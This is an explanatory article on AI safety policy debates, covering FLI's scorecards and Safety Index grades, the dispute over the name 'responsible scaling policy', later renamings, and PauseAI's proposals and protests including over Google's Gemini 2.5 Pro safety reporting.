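Anthropic's total of five ticks is weak evidence about its policy. The company earned one for proposing safety measures, and the other four for not exempting three kinds of AI and not calling for humanity's replacement. Anthropic makes large language models, so a policy that exempted them would have covered almost nothing it built. Andreessen, a venture capitalist who opposes AI regulation, also got a tick for not wanting to replace humanity.

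Counting ticks also gives each criterion the same weight. The French version of the AI Act would have imposed registration, audits and a burden of proof, but it exempted open-source models, language models and military AI. It scored only one tick more than Anthropic, which had accepted no legal duties.

FLI explained that it wanted concrete, enforceable requirements because it expected voluntary guidelines to fail under competition. By that standard, Anthropic's score of zero out of six is correct, though partly unavoidable, since a company cannot pass a law making itself liable. Anthropic could have volunteered for outside audits at ASL-3 or set a numerical limit on risk, but it had done neither.

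A more serious fault is that FLI's scorecard had no criterion for a promise to stop. Anthropic's policy contained such a promise and the British government's paper did not require one, but FLI gave both the same five ticks. Anyone using the scorecard to choose between voluntary schemes would have missed the most important difference between them.

FLI also wrote the criteria, scored every proposal and gave its own the joint second-highest score. It gave itself a cross for computation limits, because its triggers impose duties without forbidding any run. But its tick for numerical limits on risk looks generous. FLI's definition of that criterion requires a proposal to define numerical thresholds or limits, and the Safety Standards Policy leaves authorities to set the number. PauseAI got a cross for the same criterion. Yudkowsky's perfect score is also odd, because he had called for a ban,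 which leaves no large models to audit or insure. FLI gave no reasons for individual marks, but it seems to have assumed that a ban satisfies every weaker requirement.

### "So let's not pause AI"

The Future of Life Institute's document asked for an immediate pause on all AI systems that fell short of its standards while governments wrote those standards into law. But it ended with the words "So let's not pause AI", and proposed instead that developers stop building bigger and bigger models until the models were reasonably safe.

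FLI distinguished commercial AI, such as medical diagnosis and language models that help people work, from the pursuit of AGI. It argued that most of the benefits people want come from commercial AI, so society could keep them and stop pursuing AGI. Read this way, the closing line repeats the open letter of March 2023, which also left most AI research alone. However, FLI had dropped the letter's six-month limit, and the new pause would last until a developer met the standards.

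FLI's earlier demand for a pause on every system that fell short covers more than its closing line, which is about training ever-larger models. FLI's version required government audits before ASL-2 models could be released, and in October 2023 no government had a system for carrying them out. Taken literally, the pause would have included chatbots already on sale, which FLI counted among the benefits it wanted to keep. FLI probably did not intend this, but a government trying to apply the policy would have needed to know whether it required shutting down ChatGPT.

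The division between commercial AI and AGI, which FLI admitted was crude, has also become harder to draw. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were ordinary paid products that their developers also saw as steps towards AGI. FLI's policy would have delayed both models at the ASL-3 trigger.

FLI based its case for urgency partly on the forecasting site Metaculus, where over eighteen months the expected wait for AGI had dropped from twenty years to three. FLI defined AGI as AI that does all economically valuable mental work at expert level, but the forecasts were for a "weakly general" system, which is an easier milestone.

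FLI's practical disagreement with the backers of scaling policies was fairly narrow. Amodei and Christiano also wanted governments to regulate, and FLI described its policy as a more detailed variant alongside Anthropic's. They disagreed about what companies should do until there was a law. Anthropic would go on training under its own rules, while FLI wanted the companies to stop.

### How FLI later graded the policies

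In December 2024, FLI stopped scoring proposals and began grading companies in its AI Safety Index. FLI collects the evidence and chooses the criteria, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. One of the six subjects is safety frameworks, the index's name for scaling policies. The table compares grades from two Future of Life Institute reports, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026).

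| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2024 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C |
| Meta | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not included | D- |
| DeepSeek | Not included | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F |

In 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, though all six companies had promised them at the Seoul summit. The reviewers thought Anthropic's was the most thorough but judged none of the three sufficient to protect the public. They found that no company had properly specified when it would pause, and one reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion, as well as the company's own tests, should be able to trigger a pause.

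By July 2026 the grades had risen, but the reviewers' complaints about pausing had become sharper. They noted that Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also found that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if rivals lowered theirs, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had backslid too. FLI advised Anthropic to restore its unilateral commitment.

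Anthropic's framework grade therefore rose by more than a full letter while its promise to stop became weaker. The reviewers had reasons for the high grade, including detailed thresholds, a named officer responsible for the policy and outside reviews of its risk reports. But between 2024 and 2026 FLI also replaced its eight indicators for this subject, one of which was "conditional pauses", with four broader ones based on a scheme from the non-profit SaferAI, none of them specifically about pausing. Reviewers could still consider pausing, because FLI set no fixed weights, and their comments suggest that some did. Only four of the seven original reviewers were still on the panel. The higher grade is therefore poor evidence that the frameworks had become safer, although they had certainly become fuller.

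Even so, the index is better than the 2023 scorecard. A panel rather than FLI does the grading, and it uses a scale instead of ticks and publishes criticisms that a total score would hide. FLI's campaigns still affect the marks, because companies gain credit under information sharing for answering FLI's survey and for endorsing the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which FLI organised.

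Mistral, the French company that came last overall in 2026, told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its weights for others to download and modify. It has a point about some measures, since nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, but this is also why open release is harder to make safe. Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that an ASL-3 model might not be able to pass the tests for release if the company published its weights. Mistral could also have published a framework explaining how it decides what is safe to release, but it had not.

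The reviewers still wanted much of what FLI had asked governments to impose in 2023. They complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind audited its framework. When the previous edition appeared in December 2025, Tegmark said American AI companies were still "less regulated than restaurants", as The American Bazaar reported.

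By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All of them wanted their main competitors, including those in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute objected that the companies had not said what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Under its own 2023 policy, the pause would start at once, and each developer could resume when government authorities, most of which did not yet exist, judged that it had met the standards.

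## Why did critics object to the name?

Some people who criticized scaling policies in October 2023 also objected to the phrase "responsible scaling". They thought it assumed that a company could already build more powerful models responsibly, which was the point in dispute. Soares denied that any company could. Miotti and Wasil opened their case against the policies with Tegmark's remark that the phrase "sounds like it came from the same lobbying firm that coined 'clean coal'".

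Critics thought "responsible scaling" misled people in the same way as "clean coal," since coal that burns more cleanly is still dirty. A reader of Karnofsky's post wrote that it might be "more responsible than the default" to build dangerous AI under such a policy, but that calling it responsible was a different claim. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had promised to stop training if its protections were not ready, and the coal slogan came with no such promise. But people who hear only the name don't learn about Anthropic's promise.

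Politicians were already discussing responsible scaling when ARC Evals (later renamed METR) published its definition in September. ARC Evals cited a California state senator and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. METR explains in a footnote what it means by "scaling", but it never defines "responsible".

### Three assumptions

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, set out the objection most fully in late October, in a written conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. In Habryka and Greenblatt's *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Habryka argues that the name implies three things he thinks are false:

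1. How fast a company scales is the main thing that matters for acting responsibly with AI.
2. It is clearly possible to scale responsibly, since otherwise the policy would have nothing to govern.
3. An AI company should go on scaling by default.

The first objection is weak. If a bank publishes a responsible lending policy, nobody concludes that lending is its only duty. The second is fairer, because a bank with such a policy does imply that it can lend responsibly. ARC Evals had allowed that a company might have to pause indefinitely, but "responsible scaling" would be an odd name for the rules of a company that had stopped scaling. The third objection is right that the policies make scaling the default. People who object to that default need different rules, and a better name would only make the default easier to miss.

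Habryka also quoted James Payor, an AI safety researcher, who had written on Twitter that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be more honest. Payor liked the content but thought the existing name implied that there was no reason to simply stop, and he suspected that someone had chosen it to make a coordinated halt harder. There is little evidence for that suspicion. Christiano and Karnofsky, who helped shape the idea, wrote in the same week that they would prefer a worldwide pause if they could have one.

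Habryka and Greenblatt raised similar objections to ARC Evals' definition, which said that an RSP specifies what level of ability a developer "is prepared to handle safely". Habryka objected that a company can't settle this by writing it down and can only record what it believes. Greenblatt suggested adding the word "claiming" so that readers would see a claim they could dispute. ARC Evals' edits of 26 October had left the sentence unchanged.

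### Who wanted a new name?

The critics of the name had very different opinions of the documents themselves.

| Person | Role | Name | View of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | President of FLI | Proposed none | Wanted binding safety standards, and a pause until developers met them |
| Andrea Miotti | Director of Control AI | Proposed none | Rejected them in favour of a compute cap |
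| Akash Wasil | Co-author of Control AI's paper | "Voluntary safety commitments" | Preferred laws, but later saw the commitments as a foundation for them |
| Simeon Campos | Founder of the non-profit SaferAI | Wanted them marked as voluntary safety commitments | Wanted ordinary risk management instead, with repairs in the meantime |
| Oliver Habryka | Runs LessWrong | "Conditional Pause Commitments" | Liked the idea of conditional promises, but thought Anthropic's had no teeth |
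| James Payor | AI safety researcher | "AGI Scaling Policy" | Liked most of the content |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AI safety researcher | Preferred Habryka's name | Broadly supported them |
| Holden Karnofsky | Helped to develop RSPs | Leaned towards a change, proposed none | Supported them |

Campos had spent about ten months helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies, and he judged the word "responsible" as a risk manager would. In his view, a company can call an activity responsible only after estimating its risk and comparing the estimate with a limit set in advance. RSPs had no such limit. One sample threshold concerned a model that could help most people with a life sciences degree make a bioweapon. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable for a model to help only 10 per cent of them, and the policies gave no way to answer.

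He had also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction. Several put it above 1 per cent, and the highest estimate was 5 per cent. He wrote that at 1 per cent the right name would be "catastrophic scaling". American regulators require a nuclear reactor's design to keep the yearly chance of core damage to one in 10,000, so the estimates above 1 per cent were over a hundred times higher, for a far worse event. But these were the private guesses of people he had chosen, and he wanted an independent panel to do the exercise properly.

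Campos considered the principles behind RSPs wrong, so he did not think a new label would be enough. But he asked Karnofsky to have ARC Evals put a clear statement at the top of its page, so that readers could distinguish voluntary safety commitments from public policy. He expected companies to promote RSPs to governments as a model for regulation, and feared that officials would not notice how much risk the weaker versions allowed.

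In a comment to Karnofsky, Wasil wrote, "At minimum, I hope that RSPs get renamed," and said the name sounded as if it had come from a propaganda department. More ambitiously, he hoped that people working on RSPs would consider campaigning for something stronger. He also rejected the policies as an answer to extinction risk in his paper with Miotti.

His comment, which he made as an individual, seems to be the closest any pause organisation came to asking for a new name. Miotti and Wasil's paper treats "responsible capabilities scaling" and OpenAI's "risk-informed development policies" as other names for the same thing, and a new name would not have resolved any of its five objections. The old name was also useful to the campaign. Control AI had put the phrase in its web address and on the back of its truck, and a slogan against "conditional pause commitments" would have been much harder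 to write.

Most requests for a new name came from people who were not allies of the companies. Habryka, Campos, Payor and Wasil all worked outside the companies, and the first three thought promises of this kind could be useful if people described them accurately. Greenblatt and Karnofsky, who were friendlier to the policies, agreed when others raised the matter.

### Would another name have been better?

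Under Habryka's proposal, a company would state the conditions under which it would stop trying to develop AGI and those under which it would resume, and outsiders would criticise both. He thought this avoided the question of whether the whole enterprise was responsible. Greenblatt agreed that Habryka's name was better and said RSPs were basically meant to be the same thing, but he pointed out that the name leaves out protections. Under an RSP, a company need not pause over a dangerous ability if protections against it are already in place. Greenblatt tried adding "including Countermeasures" to the name and decided the result was terrible.

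The proposed name, "conditional pause commitment", might also have flattered Anthropic by making its commitment sound stronger than it was. Readers of Karnofsky's post were arguing over whether the company had meaningfully promised to pause. One argued that the ASL-3 security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked, so they would never stop it from continuing when it wanted to. A defender replied that Anthropic had to finish the checklist before it had an ASL-3 model, and would have to stop if it finished late. The defender was right about the text, but accepted that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause.

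Wasil's preferred name, "voluntary safety commitments", had the opposite problem of being too broad. When he proposed it again on LessWrong in May 2024, another participant said an RSP was distinctive because the developer makes promises about creating a model as well as releasing it, names red lines in advance, publishes a new policy before crossing them, and offers outsiders evidence that it will keep its word. A promise to have excellent security by 2026 would not qualify, because the developer would not have said what it would do if a model became dangerous in 2025. Wasil liked the list but noted that no existing document met all of it. A participant then argued that even sceptics should want a specific name for these policies, to distinguish them from better ones later. "Consider me convinced," Wasil replied, though he kept saying "voluntary commitments" because policymakers knew the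 phrase.

Others suggested "iterated" or "tiered" scaling policy. One reader joked that everybody should keep the initials but change the words, for example to "Really Slick Propaganda."

None of these people defended the word "responsible" on its merits. Greenblatt agreed that the name implied false things, but said this "doesn't seem that bad to me" and that he might be underestimating the importance of names. Karnofsky wrote that he was unsure the name still mattered, since different organisations were already using different ones. A writer who followed the companies' safety policies argued that the label was established and would change only if METR or several leading companies tried to change it. An opponent replied that names matter most to officials who have five other subjects to follow and won't read the documents. That is a plausible answer to Greenblatt, but nobody in these exchanges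 cited an official whom the name had misled.

### What the documents were called afterwards

OpenAI was the first large company to choose another name. In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team called Preparedness, which would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In its 26 October update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI explained that it had avoided the term "responsible scaling policy" because a model's abilities can improve dramatically without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms.

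OpenAI objected to the word "scaling", while the critics objected mainly to "responsible". ARC Evals had already addressed OpenAI's point in a footnote that defined scaling as any increase in abilities beyond those previously seen, including gains from better tools, prompting and fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy covered the point too, because it timed its tests by effective compute. OpenAI's reason makes sense for readers who take "scaling" to mean only bigger training runs, but it did not reflect a difference in what the policies covered.

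By 18 December OpenAI had renamed its Risk-Informed Development Policy the Preparedness Framework, presumably after the team that wrote it. The copy of the summit update in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, uses the newer name, so somebody revised the wording (*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, 2023). In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI showed no embarrassment about the term "Responsible Scaling Policies". It credited other organisations for publishing them and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches.

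One LessWrong reader saw OpenAI's choice of the name "Preparedness Framework" as a gentle attempt to move past the criticised label, and suggested renaming the site's topic page to match. Another liked "preparedness" because it would make officials ask what the company was preparing for. The topic page, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), still had that title two years later. People also kept using the old term for the new documents. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, introduced the framework as OpenAI's responsible scaling policy, "though they don't call it that".

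In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework. Four days later the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, under which sixteen companies promised to publish a "safety framework". Seven months earlier, the British government had been using the term "responsible capability scaling". The governments needed a term for sixteen companies, at least two of which already had documents under other names. That is a simpler explanation for the change than Control AI's claim that Sunak avoided the phrase, though Control AI might take the change as support. The promises still resembled RSPs, and the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* described the companies as having agreed "to RSPs in Seoul".

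METR changed its general term too. Its comparison of twelve companies' documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, uses "Responsible Scaling Policy" only for Anthropic's, a practical choice because the phrase was by then the title of one company's document. OpenAI also came to use "safety frameworks" as the general term in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Law has since influenced the wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions of covered models from California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act.

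The criticism probably had little to do with these changes. OpenAI gave a different reason at the time, and the later names suit organisations that needed one term for many companies' documents. "Safety framework" would also have been a strange choice for companies trying to satisfy people who thought the old name too reassuring, because it too suggests that the problem is under control. The critics may have made other companies less willing to adopt Anthropic's label, but none of those companies said so.

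Anthropic, which faced the criticism most directly, still calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, even though the 2026 rewrite that GovAI describes dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. If Anthropic had used the name Habryka proposed, dropping that promise would have meant changing the title too.

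## What did PauseAI say, and what were its protests about?

PauseAI, the street movement Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, took little part in the arguments over what scaling policies should be called or how they should be worded. Control AI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute all answered the policies in detail within weeks, but PauseAI seems never to have written a detailed response. Its own proposal conflicts with the policies on several points, and its American organiser attacked the thinking behind them. Its protests in 2023 and 2024 were about other things. In 2025 it did hold a protest about a company's safety promises, asking the company to keep them.

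### A guarantee before training

In the version of its proposal dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted all UN members to sign a treaty creating an international safety agency. The agency would have to approve each model release and each training run above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers could train a general system "more powerful than GPT-4" only if they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would not count.

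The numbers look hastily chosen. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, so the agency would have had to approve almost every new language model, including those trained by university students. The limit on computation was ten times higher than Control AI's cap and ten times lower than the point at which FLI wanted government approval. GPT-4 itself was probably over the limit, so a model trained with the same amount of computation would have counted as more powerful than GPT-4. By October 2024 several companies were selling models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and PauseAI did not explain whether these would have to come off the market.

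The proposal is also stricter than an RSP about dangerous abilities. Suppose a model can help someone make a pathogen but refuses to, and specialists fail to get around the refusals. METR's outline and Anthropic's policy would both allow the company to release it. PauseAI would allow a release only if independent testers found no dangerous ability in the model, and it warned that even this was not enough to rely on.

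PauseAI wanted governments to intervene well before a company's tests would trigger action. Its *4 Levels of AI safety regulation* lists four stages at which governments could regulate AI: hardware and algorithms, training, deployment, and use. Anthropic's policy dealt mostly with training and deployment. PauseAI expected the cost of training a dangerous model to fall eventually to a few thousand dollars, so it also wanted governments to consider limiting improvements in chips and the publication of better training methods. Its example of a breakthrough was the transformer, the design behind nearly all recent language models. But researchers published the transformer in 2017 as a method for machine translation, and it would have been very hard for a regulator to foresee then that it should be blocked.

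In October 2023 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocacy had no coherent policy position. PauseAI had a written proposal by the end of that month, since the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023) includes it. The 2024 version is quite specific about enforcement, listing chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections of data centres and chip factories, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. Hubinger's complaint is fairer when applied to the guarantee of safety, which PauseAI never defined. An RSP sets out what a developer should test next, but a developer reading PauseAI's proposal would not know what evidence to collect. PauseAI accepted that a guarantee might be impossible, in which case it wanted nobody ever to train such systems.

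PauseAI was also unclear about who should stop first. It told individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately, and suggested that California could act alone. It then wrote that nobody could expect a country to give up its advantage for long unless others stopped too, so a government could agree with both statements and still decide to wait.

### "Develop and then do evals"

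PauseAI's fullest comments on the reasoning behind scaling policies came from Holly Elmore, who ran its US branch. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and had worked at a think tank. She turned to AI in April 2023, after FLI's open letter, when polls persuaded her that the public was ready to support regulation. She explained her views in early 2024 in a long conversation, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*.

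Elmore did not name RSPs, but she described their method. She found it "very convenient" that people had come to believe the way to work on safety is "to develop and then do evals". Under this approach, a company makes a model more capable, tests it, and hopes the step was small enough for the test to catch any danger in time. She objected that the company must first build something it does not know to be safe. This is true of Anthropic's policy, though its defenders would answer that the last test gives some evidence about the next model and that the safety buffer covers the remaining uncertainty.

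She also rejected the idea of a "surgical" pause, which the writer Scott Alexander had described the year before in a debate about pausing. Its supporters wanted to let AI advance until researchers had learned as much as they safely could, and then stop. Elmore compared this to braking just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is, and argued that anyone who knew where it was would already have solved much of the problem. This claim is too strong. Doctors could recognise many diseases long before they could cure them, and a company might likewise discover that its model was dangerous without knowing how to fix it. She argued more convincingly that governments act slowly, so people who expect to need a pause later have to ask for it now.

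Elmore also saw a need to hurry because people become attached to AI. Users of the companion app Replika had already lost their artificial partners when the company changed its software. She thought that once people found AI useful or emotionally important, they would be less willing to limit it, even if they still considered it dangerous. If so, limiting AI after a failed test would meet more resistance in 2028 than in 2024.

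Elmore thought the most serious technical objection to a pause was that better algorithms make a limit on computation harder to enforce every year, a weakness Control AI's cap shares. She expected a pause to slow this trend because data centres would buy fewer chips, but she also wanted inspectors to watch algorithms.

Elmore told her interviewer that she would be very happy with anything that slowed development, such as hardware licences or an emergency power to shut down models. She would also have accepted a legal ceiling on what models can do, such as a ban on any system that could run a town by itself. Such a ceiling is much like an RSP's threshold, except that a government would enforce it. But she usually avoided discussing these measures, because listeners came away thinking she was campaigning for them. Leahy and Alfour had accused supporters of RSPs of asking for their second choice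 while hiding their first, whereas Elmore asked for her first choice and kept fairly quiet about the others. Her approach is less likely to mislead people, who expect campaigners to settle for less than they demand, but it left officials guessing which lesser measures she would have welcomed.

### What the protesters demanded

PauseAI began protesting months before the first scaling policy existed. Its own list of events includes a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office from 19 to 22 May 2023, a few days before the one at Microsoft's Brussels office that is often described as its first. The London protest was tiny, and Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* mentions a "two-man demo" that year in King's Cross, where DeepMind has its offices. The London and Brussels protests both called for an international summit on pausing AI. Others followed that summer at Parliament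 Square, at a talk by Sam Altman in Melbourne, outside the British Office for AI and Foreign Office, and in The Hague.

The table lists the main protests after Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Stop the AI Race, a separate group, organised the two San Francisco protests in 2026.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Demand | Company's response | Was a scaling policy a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
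| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | 25 | Stop giving away model weights | None known | No |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities in six countries | Unclear | Rules that apply before training; companies to back a pause in principle | None known | No |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Unclear | A pause | Not aimed at one company | Not by name |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Dozens | Stop working for the Pentagon; stop developing AGI | None known | No |
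| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries, including at OpenAI in San Francisco | About a dozen in San Francisco | A pause and an international treaty | OpenAI did not answer a reporter | No |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | More than 100 expected | Keep the safety promises made in Seoul | A general statement about safety | Partly: promises about testing, but not DeepMind's own framework |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | More than 300 | Chief executives to support a pause publicly | None known | No |
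| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | About 200 | The same | None known | No |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | Unclear | Chief executives to promise a pause if their rivals pause | None known | No |

Elmore organised the Meta protest, which took place ten days after Anthropic's policy took effect. She objected to Meta publishing its models' weights, which anyone could then copy and alter. Meta had no scaling policy to criticise. Journalists were very interested, and she suspected this was partly because many of them already had complaints about Meta.

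According to the announcement, the protests of 21 October 2023 took place in San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. They fell in the same week as Control AI's truck and the *Guardian*'s interview with Leahy. The organisers asked governments to make rules that apply before training starts, because a new ability is hard to contain once it exists. This conflicts with a policy of testing during training, though the organisers did not make the comparison. They also asked companies that felt trapped in a race to say openly that they would support a pause in principle. Elmore thought the event drew less attention than the Meta protest, even though everyone wore orange shirts, because reporters could not see who was in conflict with whom.

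Eleven days later, PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park on the first day of the summit. The British government was promoting "responsible capability scaling" there, which made it the most likely place for a protest against the policies. But in its notice to supporters, Campaign for AI Safety left the argument against the policies to Control AI and described its own billboards as a call for a pause on scaling.

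After the October protests, Elmore decided to protest at company offices again, where the dispute would be easier to follow. She chose OpenAI for 12 February 2024 because it was the leading developer. In its announcement, PauseAI (2024) complained that OpenAI was trying to build AI smarter than humans, and that in January it had deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, shortly before the press reported that it was working with the Pentagon. The protesters demanded that OpenAI end that work and take no military clients. Elmore mistakenly described the change as one to OpenAI's charter, a separate document setting out its mission.

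Elmore admitted that the Pentagon contract was mainly a "news peg" and that she had been planning a more general protest before the story broke. She considered small, specific demands "performative" because she knew OpenAI would refuse them. She also hoped that protests would make jobs at OpenAI less prestigious, which might make hiring harder. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported that dozens of people attended. No AGI, which joined PauseAI at the protest, opposed building human-level AI at all, while PauseAI would accept it if developers could make it safe.

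One argument in the announcement applies to scaling policies. PauseAI wrote that if OpenAI could revise its ethical and safety limits for convenience, nobody could trust them. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework eight weeks earlier, but PauseAI did not mention it in the protest.

PauseAI held its next international protest on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported that about a dozen people were outside OpenAI with signs urging employees to quit. OpenAI presented a new model the same day. PauseAI's spokesman, Liron Shapira, hoped regulators in Seoul would establish that companies had no right to decide for themselves to release ever more advanced AI. Meindertsma wanted a treaty, and said the 22 people in the room were the only ones who could stop the race.

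The summit produced the companies' voluntary safety commitments instead. The post *New voluntary commitments* describes these as basically a promise to make RSPs and calls them very encouraging. Its one complaint is that hardly anyone checked what such documents contained or whether companies followed them. Over the following year PauseAI called more protests, in several countries in November 2024 and around the Paris summit in February 2025, again asking for a pause or more attention to safety. PauseAI then began to check one company's promises.

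None of the 2023 and 2024 protests on PauseAI's list targeted Anthropic, which published the first scaling policy. If the movement had wanted to protest against RSPs, Anthropic's office was the obvious place to start. Elmore's comments suggest a practical reason for choosing other targets. Protesters can explain "stop giving away dangerous models" or "stop working for the Pentagon" on a flyer, but they need several minutes and an interested listener to explain what is wrong with a safety buffer.

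### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's promises

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concentrates on two of them. Under commitment I, companies would assess a model's risks before deploying it, and would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, they would explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks. PauseAI gives this timeline for 2025:

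- **25 March:** Google lets anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free of charge, and publishes nothing about safety tests.
- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that there is no model card, or safety report, because the release is "experimental".
- **9 April:** *Fortune* asks whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, took part. Google does not answer that question, but says it tested the model before release.
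- **16 April:** Google releases a "preview" version, which PauseAI considered essentially the same model, with a model card that does not mention outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google adds a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

Google published further technical reports by June, but did not name the testers in any of them or say whether the testers included a government. PauseAI concluded that Google had broken the spirit of commitment I and explicitly broken commitment VIII.

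The first charge is weak because commitment I, as PauseAI quotes it, requires a company to assess risks, and Google said it had done so. PauseAI's complaint about the late report fits other promises better. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) cites both a code of conduct agreed through the G7, under which companies would publicly report their systems' abilities and limitations, and similar promises made in Seoul.

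The second charge is much stronger. Because commitment VIII includes the words "if at all", Google could easily have kept it by writing that no government had tested the model. It did not do so, even after a reporter asked. Google's best defence is that the commitment, as quoted, sets no deadline.

Calling the model "experimental" was a poor excuse when anyone with an internet connection could use it. It also showed a weakness in scaling policies generally. Many of their duties begin when a company deploys a model, so a company that decides what counts as deployment can choose when those duties begin.

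On 30 June 2025 PauseAI protested near DeepMind's offices in King's Cross. It had expected more than 100 people and afterwards described the protest as its biggest yet. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) gives the message as "Stick to your commitments". The group wanted Google to accept that a model counts as deployed once it is publicly available, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to state which governments and independent groups had tested each model and when. Foot reported the group's claim that companies had promised to let independent bodies test models before release, but what they signed promised only that they would consider outside results where appropriate.

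Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to developing AI safely and would keep adapting its testing and reporting. It did not answer any of the three demands.

PauseAI acknowledged that it was now asking a company to honour voluntary promises, although its ultimate goal was a moratorium. It did not think existing models could cause mass destruction, but it argued that companies allowed to ignore promises while the risks were low would ignore them later too. It also wanted to protect the standing of the safety summits and make regulation easier to pass. Unlike Control AI, PauseAI thought voluntary promises were useful, because the public would learn more if companies kept them, and breaches would help make the case for a law.

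On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, repeating the three demands. Its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, though press reports gave the number as 60. Among them were Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covered the letter in *Fortune*, and *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* quotes the *TIME* article that broke the story.

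In April, Google refused to tell *Fortune* whether it had given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's release. *TIME* later established that it had not. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK has drawn attention to the timing, but Google may have planned the access anyway. The letter did have some effect in Parliament, where several of the MPs who signed it spoke in a debate on AI safety that December.

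When safety researchers discussed the letter online, one agreed that Google had not fully complied but complained that Meta and xAI were far worse at publishing test results. Others replied that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer with its headquarters in Britain, and that the other two already had bad reputations. Google was therefore a sensible target for British politicians, although readers of the letter could easily have concluded that it was the worst offender.

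### Asking chief executives to back a pause

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Their main demand had shifted from existing promises to a pause. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), they wanted the heads of the leading companies to support one publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules. Hassabis had already said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. They also criticised the British government for passing no new law on AI safety.

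The organisers had made a similar request to companies in October 2023, when few people paid attention. This time PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with harm from existing AI products. The two groups brought roughly equal numbers of people, which was unusual because people who worry about present harms have often seen talk of extinction as a distraction. PauseAI's press release does not mention scaling policies, although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally that same month.

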